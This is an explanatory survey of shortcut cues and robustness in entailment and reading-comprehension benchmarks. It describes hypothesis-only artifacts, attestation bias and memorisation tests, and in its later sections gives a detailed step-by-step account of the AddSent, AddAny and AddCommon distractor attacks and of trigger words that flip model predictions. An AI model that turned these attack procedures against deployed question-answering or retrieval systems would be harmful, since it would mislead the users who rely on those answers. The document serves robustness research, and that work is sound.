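The scores on SNLI and MNLI come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses, who used quick ways of inventing one for each label. Gururangan and colleagues found that entailed hypotheses tend to use general words such as "animal" and "instrument". Neutral ones add details or reasons, with words such as "tall", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions often contain "nobody" or "no", or describe someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity in a photograph. Length is also a clue, since about half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral.

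The instructions for SNLI may have encouraged this. In their example about two dogs in a field, the entailed sentence used "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral sentence added a purpose, "to catch a stick". "Outdoors" became one of the words most typical of entailment in the dataset.

Poliak and colleagues measure how strongly a word w gives away a label l as

p(l | w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

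where count(w, l) is the number of times w occurs in hypotheses with that label. For contradiction, the value was 0.88 for "sleeping" and 1.00 for "Nobody", which occurred 52 times. This helps to explain why ESIM rejected nearly every entailed hypothesis once Wallace and colleagues had put "nobody" in front of it. No single word covers much of the data, however, so the classifiers must rely on many small cues.

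The high score on SPR has a different cause. Its hypotheses state, for example, that someone or something was sentient, and a reader can tell without the premise that this is true of experts and false of a campaign. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of bias because it reflects the real world rather than how people happened to write the data.

### Do systems with both texts use these cues?

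A hypothesis-only score measures how much a system could get right without the premise, but not whether a system given both texts ignores the premise. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy items, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. Given both texts, ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI items and 71.3% on the hard ones. On MNLI, it scored 86.2% on the easy items and 59.3% on the hard ones.

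Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the cues. The gap supports this conclusion, but ESIM's 71.3% on the hard items is also good evidence that it used the premise, because the obvious cues in those items point to a wrong label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a similar mixture of cue use and premise use for ELECTRA-small, a fine-tuned encoder that scored 61.6% on SNLI after training on hypotheses alone and 89.4% after training on both texts.

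Deleting the easy items would not fix a dataset. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, "no" would become a cue for the other two labels. The easy items are also correctly labelled, and a model can learn useful facts from some of them, such as that a dog is an animal.

Asking language models to write the hypotheses makes the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions that SNLI's human writers had received. A BERT model given only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. In a manual check, GPT-4's labels were at least as reliable as SNLI's, but its hypotheses were repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 training pairs, mostly in hypotheses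 labelled as contradictions.

### Withholding the question or the passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, ran the same kind of test on five question answering datasets. To withhold the question, they gave each passage a random one. To withhold the passage, they replaced it with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. These are some of their results, in F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the others:

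| Dataset | Task | Both texts | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | pick a span from the passage | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| CNN | fill in a name, with all names replaced by codes | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% |
| Who-did-What | fill in a person's name | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% |
| Children's Book Test | fill in a noun in the story's next sentence | 70.7% | 54.0% | 36.7% |

On the Children's Book Test, one model predicted missing verbs more accurately without the story (55.7%) than with it (52.5%). The sentence around a gap is often enough to identify the missing verb.

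SQuAD was the hardest dataset to solve from half of the input. An entailment system chooses from the same three labels every time, so a cue in the hypothesis can be enough to pick the right one. A SQuAD system has to find a span that differs from passage to passage, and one passage can have several questions with different answers, so the question or the passage alone is of little use.

The low scores show only that a system needs some part of the question, which could be a single word. For example, the triggers of Wallace and colleagues worked against BiDAF on every "who" question cut down to the word "who".

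### When the model already believes the hypothesis

Language models can label entailment pairs without training on the dataset, so they need not have learned its writers' habits. But they have another reason to ignore the premise, since they may already have read that the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They tested for it with Levy/Holt, a dataset in which premise and hypothesis each link the same two things with one verb phrase:

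1. They showed the model only the hypothesis, such as "George Bush is a politician from Texas", and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. If the model answered "true", the hypothesis counted as attested.
2. They replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas", which entails the hypothesis, became "George Bush resided in Texas", which does not.
3. They asked the model whether the new premise entailed the hypothesis. The correct answer was now nearly always no.

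GPT-3.5 wrongly answered "entailment" for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses, which it treated as true, and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B and 2.0 for PaLM-540B. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypothesis by chance. These cases inflate the error rates somewhat, but they would explain the gap only if nearly all of them involved attested hypotheses.

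Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true hardly helped. The two error rates fell to 39.0% and 17.6%.

The names in a sentence seem to trigger the memory. McKenna and colleagues took the original premises and replaced the names in both premise and hypothesis with other common names of the same type, so that an inference about India exporting rice became one about Helsinki exporting Granny Smith apples. The correct label stayed the same, but the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%. This oversensitivity has the same source as the failure to respond to a random premise.

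Ordinary test scores can hide the bias, because it often leads to the right answer. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", and a model can get this right just by remembering the second sentence. "Apple bought Samsung" also entails "Apple owns Samsung", but relying on memory here leads to the wrong answer. McKenna and colleagues scored the two kinds of pair separately, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when memory agreed with the correct label and 10.8 when it did not.

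*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an even wider gap in Llama 3 70B, with scores of 81.1 and almost 0. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the model no worked examples, whereas McKenna and colleagues had given four, so the two studies don't show that the bias had grown.

Liu and colleagues also found a way to exploit the bias. Their program prompts the model for other true statements that use the premise's verb phrase, prompts it to judge whether the matching hypothesis follows from each, and averages the answers. A hypothesis that follows from a true premise is also true, so the answer the model would give from memory tends to match the logically correct one. Llama 3's score on the difficult pairs rose to 23.8, while its score on the others fell to 69.6.

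McKenna and colleagues described a second bias, which *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) tested on Llama 3, Mistral and a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. The models tend to predict entailment when the hypothesis has a more common verb than the premise. A model can do this by comparing the frequencies of the two verbs, without working out whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Llama 3 70B scored 84.3 on pairs that fit the pattern and 70.6 on pairs that did not, and fine-tuning on entailment data widened the gap in all four models tested.

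The frequency rule is a sensible guess because general words are more common than specific ones, and entailment usually goes from the specific to the general. This is probably why training reinforces the rule.

### Removing words from both texts

A less drastic test keeps both texts but deletes every word of one class, such as nouns. *NLI Data Sanity Check* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to MNLI. Without its nouns, one hypothesis reads "The third was a different from the first two". BERT still labelled 69.8% of the pairs without nouns correctly, compared with 83.7% of the intact pairs. With only the nouns and verbs left, its accuracy was 52.9%.

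Researchers have also shuffled the words of each text and found that encoders keep much of their accuracy. This is not very surprising in sentiment analysis, because a word like "riveting" is favourable wherever it appears, but it is more worrying in entailment, where word order determines who did what to whom.

A language model might pass such a test for another reason. MNLI has been online for years, so the model may recognise a damaged item from its training text. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, set out to separate the two explanations with eight language models and several fine-tuned encoders. They measure the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

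R = 100 × (s_pert − c) / (s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact items, s_pert is the score on altered items, and c is the score from random guessing. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on intact pairs and 72.8% without nouns. With three labels, c is 33.3%, so R = 100 × 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72.

Raw accuracy can be misleading for language models, because damaged text makes them favour one answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MNLI pairs with the nouns removed. To correct for this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, where they could, subtracted each answer's average score over all items from its score on each item before picking the model's answer. This raised DeepSeek's R from 22 to 49.

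The table gives R after the removal of nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three parts:

| System | MNLI, intact | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, intact | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
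| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The systems that answered directly all kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers were trying to fool a model. When all the words were shuffled, the six language models with comparable scores kept 32% to 52% on MNLI but only 2% to 26% on ANLI. The two OLMo models, which differ mainly in size, had similar results. The difference between MNLI and ANLI therefore seems to depend more on the dataset than on the system.

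Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran it on only 400 items per task, and one model isn't enough to tell whether reasoning in general removes the contrast between the two datasets.

Their results for adverbs, a class that normally includes "not" and "never", fit the idea that MNLI's cues matter. Removing adverbs hurt all four open models more on MNLI, where they kept 73% to 77%, than on ANLI, where they kept 82% to 84%. Removing numbers hurt them more on ANLI, where they kept only 65% to 71%, than on MNLI, where they kept at least 96%.

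A model can have a high R and still use the premise. For example, without nouns, "Two dogs are running through a field" and "The dogs are not running" become "Two are running through a" and "The are not running", and a reader comparing them would still guess contradiction. When the researchers removed the premise entirely, the four open models kept only 17% to 39% on MNLI, compared with 47% to 70% when only the nouns were removed. Much of what they kept without nouns must therefore have come from the words left in the premise.

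### Memorised items or familiar cues?

OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search an earlier version of it for 13-word strings from the test items. They found 21% of the MNLI premises and about 72% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI, which come from Wikipedia. If memorization made the models more robust, they should have been more robust on ANLI than on MNLI, but they were not. They were also no more robust on items whose premises were found in the training text than on the rest. The search misses paraphrased copies, and nobody outside the companies that make the commercial models can run it on those models' training text.

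They also repeated the split into easy and hard items, using a new hypothesis-only classifier. On MNLI, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when the nouns were removed, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. Qwen and the smaller OLMo model showed the same pattern, but the commercial models mostly did not, and GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items without nouns. The split depends on one simple classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, so many of the "hard" items may contain cues that it missed.

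The best evidence comes from items that no model could have memorised. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses in two styles. The first style followed MNLI's instructions and examples, and the second avoided the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended ones. This left 168 items in the first style and 148 in the second. Another 52 pairs came from revisions of Wikipedia articles, for a total of 368.

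| Model | Intact: MNLI style | Intact: cue-free | R without nouns: MNLI style | R without nouns: cue-free | R with only nouns and verbs: MNLI style | R with only nouns and verbs: cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0% | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4% | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 98.2% | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4% | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
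| Grok 4.7 | 98.2% | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | not run | not run |

When nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the other set, although the difference was small for DeepSeek. Memorization can't explain this, because both sets were new. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed for all seven models tested. That version removes function words such as "not" and "no", and 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions contain a negation word.

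The reversal is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it seems, because deleting "not" can change the correct answer when that word makthe hypothesis contradict its premise. Even a perfect reader would then lose points. A comparison within the MNLI-style items gives stronger evidence. When nouns were removed, models lost 11 to 28 points less on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. The difference was statistically significant for seven of the eight models, including Grok and the other commercial models.

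All eight models nevertheless scored between 93% and 98% on the intact cue-free items. They evidently use a cue when there is one, but can draw the inference without it. ESIM and BERT, by contrast, had little else to rely on when the shortcut gave the wrong answer on HANS. We therefore cannot tell from a high MNLI score whether a model used a cue or drew the inference.

The cue-free items are few and fairly easy, since the researchers discarded every pair whose labels did not match the intended one. Most items have a label from only one volunteer, and none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so the two styles differ in more than their cues. The scores of 93% to 98% therefore show that the models can handle clear cases, but they are weaker evidence about subtle ones.

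### Answering from knowledge instead of the passage

A model can also answer correctly without one of the texts because it already knows the subject. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this on 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical dataset that pairs each question with passages of evidence. A classifier that saw only the questions' wording did no better than always answering "yes", so the questions contain no obvious cues. Without any evidence, five language models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On MNLI, the same models kept 26% to 51% when they saw only the hypothesis.

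The models had probably learned much of the answer in training. That would be a strength in a medical quiz, but it makes the dataset a poor test of whether they use the evidence. McKenna and colleagues measured the same behaviour, but it does no harm on BioASQ because the evidence mostly agrees with the answer a well-trained model would give without it. BioASQ therefore cannot test what happens when a passage contradicts what the model has learned.

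## How does one added sentence mislead a question answering system?

Adding text to a passage can show whether a question answering system distinguishes a sentence that answers the question from one that resembles it. Jia and Liang published the best-known attack of this kind in 2017. According to one of their passages, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. An ensemble of BiDAF models, which combines the predictions of several copies, correctly answered "John Elway". Jia and Liang then added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the end of the passage, and the answer changed to "Jeff Dean".

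### AddSent in four steps

Jia and Liang call their main attack AddSent. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. **Alter the question.** The program replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites from WordNet, and names and numbers with their nearest neighbours among the GloVe vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to replace, it leaves the example unaltered.
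2. **Invent an answer of the same type.** Jia and Liang defined 26 types of answer and chose one false answer for each, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person. The correct answer here is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as a person, place or organisation, and the false answer for that type is "Central Park".
3. **Turn both into a statement.** About 50 handwritten rules convert questions into statements. The rule for this question produces "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
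4. **Have people repair and check it.** Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar of the sentence. Three others then discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the correct answer. The program runs the model on the passage with each remaining version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The first step is meant to keep the example valid, because a sentence about NBC's foreign business does not answer a question about ABC's domestic business. The third step keeps the rest of the question's wording, so the sentence still looks relevant.

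The new sentence always goes at the end of the passage. Jia and Liang avoided the middle because a new sentence there could separate a word like "he" from the name it refers to. They avoided the beginning because readers expect the first sentence to introduce the topic.

### Three variants and the access they need

AddOneSent adds one of the approved sentences at random. It never runs the model, so every system is tested on the same items, as in a challenge set.

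AddAny drops the requirement that the added text be a sentence. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position, it tries 20 random common words and every word of the question, and keeps the word that minimises the expected F1 score:

expected F1 = Σ P(a′) × F1(a′, a)

Here a is the correct answer, and P(a′) is the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer a′. The attack needs these probabilities because most single-word changes leave the model's final answer unchanged, so that answer alone couldn't guide the search. The attack stops when the model's answer shares no words with the correct one. If three passes fail, it adds four new random starting sequences and makes three more passes over all five. For a ten-word question, that can take about 5,400 runs of the model.

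AddCommon works in the same way but draws only on the common words, so it does not deliberately copy the question.

| Attack | Text added | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| AddSent | the most harmful approved sentence | a few runs per question, final answers only |
| AddOneSent | a random approved sentence | none |
| AddAny | ten words, including words from the question | up to thousands of runs, with probabilities |
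| AddCommon | ten common words | up to thousands of runs, with probabilities |

### What the attacks found

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 questions from SQuAD's development set. These are the F1 scores of the four systems they used while designing the attacks, and of crowdworkers:

| Attack | Match-LSTM | Match-LSTM ensemble | BiDAF | BiDAF ensemble | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
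| none | 71.4% | 75.4% | 75.5% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| AddSent | 27.3% | 29.4% | 34.3% | 34.2% | 79.5% |
| AddOneSent | 39.0% | 41.8% | 45.7% | 46.9% | 89.2% |
| AddAny | 7.6% | 11.7% | 4.8% | 2.7% | not tested |
| AddCommon | 38.9% | 51.0% | 41.7% | 52.6% | not tested |

AddAny lowered the four systems' average score from 75.7% to 6.7%. Jia and Liang then ran AddSent on twelve other published models. Across all sixteen, the average fell from 75.4% to 36.4%, and no model scored above 47%. The two highest-scoring models under this attack were versions of the Mnemonic Reader, which relates distant parts of a passage. Several other models scored slightly higher than these two on ordinary questions.

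People also lost 13.1 points under AddSent, but much of that loss occurs because AddSent counts the worst result among up to five versions of each question, and people sometimes make mistakes even on unaltered text. If a group of readers errs on one question in 20, the chance that at least one of five groups errs is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. AddOneSent avoids this problem by using only one version. People lost 3.4 points under AddOneSent, while the sixteen models lost an average of 29.

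When models that had answered a question exactly right got it wrong under AddSent, they picked a span from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People did so in only 27.3% of their new errors, so most of those errors were unrelated to the attack.

Jia and Liang also read 100 of the examples that misled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one had an added sentence that a reader could take as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven of the added sentences had minor grammatical errors. Few successful attacks on this system therefore depended on a wrong label, unlike many word-replacing attacks on entailment.

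### Were the models matching words?

Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, point out that most SQuAD answers are in sentences phrased much like the question. In an ordinary passage, a system can therefore usually find the right sentence by choosing the one whose wording is most similar to the question's. AddSent adds a sentence that is often even more similar.

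If models work this way, they should resist the attack better when the original passage also closely matches the question. Jia and Liang compared questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly under attack with those it got wrong. Four consecutive words from the question also appeared in the original passage for 41.5% of the first group, compared with 21.0% of the second.

The questions the model still got right were also shorter, and 32.7% of them had at most eight words, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. AddSent has to change at least one word of the question. In a short question, this may remove most of the added sentence's resemblance to the question, while in a long one many words remain the same. Length cannot explain the result for four-word runs, because a longer question contains more such runs and so has more chances to match the passage.

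AddAny and AddCommon can be compared more directly, because the two searches differ only in whether they may use the question's words. AddAny, which may use them, lowered the four systems' average F1 to 6.7%, while AddCommon lowered it to 46.1%. Using the question's words therefore made the attack far more effective. But AddCommon still lowered the average by about 30 points, so matching words is not the systems' only weakness.

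AddAny partly exploits weaknesses particular to one model. BiDAF scored 4.8% on word sequences chosen to mislead it, but 57.1% on sequences chosen to mislead Match-LSTM. AddSent's sentences transferred better between models, so it seems to exploit a more widely shared weakness. BiDAF scored 40.3% on AddSent sentences chosen to mislead Match-LSTM, compared with 45.7% on approved sentences picked at random.

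Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, examined which shared words matter. They studied QANet, an attention network that scored 84.6% F1 on SQuAD, using a method called integrated gradients. The method estimates how much each part of the question contributed to the model's answer:

contributionᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the question as a list of numbers, x′ is an empty question, and F is the probability of the model's answer. As α rises from 0 to 1, the input moves from the empty question to the real one. At each point, the gradient measures how much the probability changes when input i changes slightly, and the integral adds up these gradients.

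Of 1,000 added sentences, 508 misled QANet. The attack succeeded 37% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective in the question that the model had relied on heavily, and 60% of the time otherwise. For example, one question asks where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product, and QANet relied heavily on "Australia". Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand had no effect, but QANet's answer changed when the sentence placed Adelaide in Australia.

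That example is weaker evidence than the overall rates, because Mudrakarta and colleagues also moved the rewritten sentence to the start of the passage. Keeping more of the question's words can also make an example less valid. In another of their examples, the question is which country Abhisit Vejjajiva was prime minister of, and in the added sentence he was "chief minister" of the country of Chicago. Some readers might accept Chicago as an answer.

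The attack works best when the added sentence keeps the words the model relies on and changes the ones it ignores. QANet relied little on "Super" in a question about a Super Bowl, so a sentence about a "Champ Bowl" could mislead it. QANet gave some shared words more weight than others, but it still did not check whether the sentence was about the right event.

### Oversensitivity or overstability?

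Researchers disagree about what to call this failure. Jia and Liang call it overstability, but *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) counts added distractors, along with typos and paraphrases, among the meaning-preserving changes to which models are oversensitive.

Both names fit, because they compare different pairs of inputs. If we compare the passage with and without the distractor, the correct answer stays the same and the model's answer changes. By the definitions given earlier, that is oversensitivity. (Strictly, the added sentence preserves the answer rather than the meaning, since it states something new.)

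Jia and Liang compare two sentences instead, such as the earlier pair about Tesla and Tadakatsu moving to Chicago. A model shows overstability if it misses the change in meaning and answers the question about Tesla with "Chicago" in both cases.

How the failure is labeled affects the choice of remedy. Training a model to ignore added text addresses oversensitivity, but the model could learn to ignore the text because of where it appears rather than what it means.

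### Why retraining on the attack was not enough

Jia and Liang found this when they retrained BiDAF on the original training examples together with altered versions, which they made by running the first three steps of AddSent without the human repairs. They then tested the model on AddSent and on a variant called AddSentMod, which puts the added sentence at the start of the passage and uses different false answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

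| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3% | 39.2% |

The retrained model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual false answers. Either behavior would protect it from AddSent even if it never compared the sentence with the question.

*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* describes a similar result with much less data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith took a BiDAF model trained on SQuAD and fine-tuned it on 400 examples with distractors. This closed more than 60% of the gap between its ordinary and adversarial scores, but lowered its score on ordinary SQuAD by about 7%. They also suspect that the model learned to avoid the last sentence. That habit would hurt its accuracy on ordinary passages, where the last sentence may contain the answer. Jia and Liang's model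 lost less than a point on SQuAD, probably because its training data still included the unaltered passages.

Wang and Bansal tried to remove both clues. Their program, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random place in the passage. It also takes each false answer from a different SQuAD question with the same type of answer, instead of using one fixed answer per type. They trained a stronger version of BiDAF, with altered examples making up 20% of the data, and tested it on several versions of the attack:

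| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor at the start | Distractor at a random place | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.7% | 42.5% | 41.5% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.8% | 79.6% | 52.0% | 59.0% | 46.9% |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.5% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 76.0% | 77.1% |

The middle row also separates the effects of the two clues that Jia and Liang had changed together. Moving the distractor to the start lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 28 points, and changing the false answers as well lowered it by another five, so position was by far the more important clue.

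To test the effect of position further, Wang and Bansal trained one model with the distractor always inserted as the third sentence and another with it always inserted as the sixth. They reasoned that a model reading in both directions can learn a position counted from either end. SQuAD passages are typically only a few sentences long, so the sixth sentence is often near the end. As they predicted, the model trained with distractors in sixth place scored much higher when the test distractor came last (77.7%) than when it came first (64.4%). The model trained with distractors in third place scored 75.5% when the test distractor came last and 72.8% when it came first.

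To help the model handle the opposites that AddSent inserts, they also gave it two extra signals for each word, indicating whether the other text contains a synonym or an opposite of that word, according to WordNet. Ordinary word vectors do not clearly separate the two. After ordinary training, the signals raised the AddSent score by only two points, to 44.6%. Combined with AddSentDiverse, the signals raised the score from 77.0% to 78.9% and restored nearly all of the small loss on SQuAD. The model seems to have needed examples in which an opposite made a sentence irrelevant before it could use the signals.

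Of the remaining errors reviewed, about 64% were on questions the model also got wrong without a distractor. In a third of the errors, the model's answer was a span inside the distractor, and some of those distractors did answer the question.

These results are much better evidence of robustness than a high score on AddSent alone. But every test sentence was made the same way, by altering the question and supplying a false answer. AddSent also takes its opposites from WordNet, the same source as the extra signals, so part of the improvement may not extend to distractors written in another way.

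Some later work has the same problem of training and testing on one attack. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) raised the exact match score of ELECTRA-base, a fine-tuned encoder, on AddSent from 68.9% to 88.4% by adding AddSent examples to its training data. They did not move the distractor, so we cannot tell from the score whether the model learned to compare sentences or just to recognise the attack.

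### The same attack on fine-tuned encoders

Pretraining reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) attacked BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT, a version of BERT designed to represent spans of text, with added sentences in the style of AddOneSent. In one example, the question asks for the name of the body of water to the east, and the correct answer is the Colorado River. The added sentence gives "Sea" as the name of the body of water to the west.

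Tran and colleagues also asked whether training on SQuAD 2.0 helps. Its unanswerable questions resemble the passage without matching it, so they should teach a model to notice the kind of mismatch that AddSent creates. This table gives F1 on answerable questions, before and after the attack:

| Model | Trained on SQuAD 1.1 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0 | Trained on SQuAD 2.0, not allowed to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
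| BERT | 88.4% → 63.8% | 78.4% → 55.2% | 88.5% → 69.6% |
| RoBERTa | 91.5% → 70.5% | 84.8% → 58.0% | 91.4% → 75.1% |
| SpanBERT | 91.5% → 68.6% | 85.8% → 58.9% | 91.3% → 75.8% |

The attack caused more errors in the version of RoBERTa trained on unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0), but most of them were abstentions rather than wrong answers. The SQuAD 1.1 version switched from a correct answer to a wrong span on 24.5% of the questions. The SQuAD 2.0 version did so on only 8.0%, but switched from a correct answer to abstaining on another 20.5%. Abstaining is also an error here, because the answer is still in the passage.

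Tran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model detects the attack but can't fully overcome it. That is probably true of some questions, but on the questions where RoBERTa abstained, its second choice scored only 44.7%, slightly below the 50.3% that the SQuAD 1.1 version scored on the same questions. For many of them, then, RoBERTa would have given a wrong span if it hadn't abstained. Forbidding the model to abstain also requires knowing in advance that every question has an answer.

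In their work on altered questions, Welbl and colleagues trained BERT to abstain when a name in the question no longer fitted the passage. Its F1 rose from 66.0% to 70.3% on AddSent and from 74.9% to 76.5% on AddOneSent. These small gains cannot come from learning where a distractor usually appears, since the model saw none in training. They suggest that closer attention to names in the question also helps the model reject a misleading sentence.

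How far scores fall depends heavily on how researchers generate the added sentences. In *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) used a software toolkit's version of AddSentDiverse. It reduced F1 from 87.1% to 32.5% for BERT, from 93.7% to 46.4% for DeBERTa, a newer encoder, and from 88.2% to 70.8% for GPT-3.5 with one worked example. BERT's score under attack was about half what it was in the study by Tran and colleagues, so scores from different studies are a poor basis for ranking models. *EXCISE* (2026) reports that a single distractor still changes some of the correct answers that language models give to medical questions.

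Other tests also suggest that encoders rely on words shared between the question and the passage. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) reports that BERT models trained on five datasets did not generalise well to questions that could not be solved with simple cues such as this overlap.

### Traps in ordinary passages

AddSent can be criticised for adding sentences that nobody would write, such as one about the Champ Bowl. *DuReader_robust* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses passages that already contain a misleading span, taken from Chinese text that Baidu's search engine had returned for real users' questions. One passage says that people used to think the string around rice dumplings came from hemp leaves, but that it actually comes from the palm tree. Asked where the string comes from, BERT answered "hemp leaves". That phrase is closer to the words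 of the question, but it appears in the passage only as a mistaken belief.

To build the trap set, a program searched natural passages for those with several names, dates or quantities of the same type as the answer. Language experts then wrote new questions designed to mislead, each sharing many words with a sentence that contains a wrong answer. For example, one passage gives 30 to 40 minutes as the time an adult takes to walk three kilometres, and 5 to 10 minutes as the time to drive that far. The original question was about walking, and an expert changed it to driving. The sentence about walking still shares most of its words with the new question, but the time it gives is now the wrong answer.

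A second set contains paraphrases of users' questions, which test for oversensitivity. These are the F1 scores, calculated on Chinese characters rather than words:

| Model | Ordinary test set | Paraphrased questions | Traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.9% | 69.3% | 38.4% |
| ERNIE | 80.5% | 73.9% | 38.3% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 84.2% | 75.2% | 47.0% |

BERT lost about 12 points on paraphrases and 42 on traps, but this doesn't show that traps are nearly four times as harmful. Tang and colleagues kept a trap question only if ERNIE or RoBERTa got it wrong. They chose half of the paraphrases because one of those models had changed its answer, and included the other half regardless of how the models answered. A set containing only traps that fooled a model produces low scores even if most traps of that kind would not have worked. They didn't use BERT to select the questions, but it may well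 share many of the other models' weaknesses.

Comparing questions within the trap set is more informative, because they all passed through the same filter. The more words the trap shared with the question, the lower the F1 scores of BERT and ERNIE. The larger RoBERTa model was less prone to this error. Ordinary text can therefore mislead these systems much as AddSent does, although the study does not show how often a search user would encounter such a passage.

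## What do distracting passages do to language models that read long inputs?

A SQuAD system reads one paragraph, but a language model often receives much more. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents that may help with the user's question and adds them to the prompt, which may also contain earlier conversation and tool output. Search programs return many passages that are related to a question without answering it, so a prompt can contain distractors whether or not an attacker put them there. Many recent models also reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to check whether a passage applies but also more opportunities to make mistakes.

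Research on this problem in language models began with arithmetic word problems. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each problem in a set, which substantially reduced the accuracy of the models of the time, as Zhang, Koyejo and Yang recount in *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026).

Later studies use the word "distractor" for texts that mislead a model in different ways. Suppose the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, and one passage in the prompt gives the right figure. The prompt might also contain:

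- **Text that resembles the question.** Another passage gives the wage for 2016. It is true, but it concerns the wrong year. AddSent creates distractors of this kind.
- **Text that asserts a false answer.** Another passage gives a wrong figure for 2015. The passages now contradict each other, and careful reading can't settle which is right.
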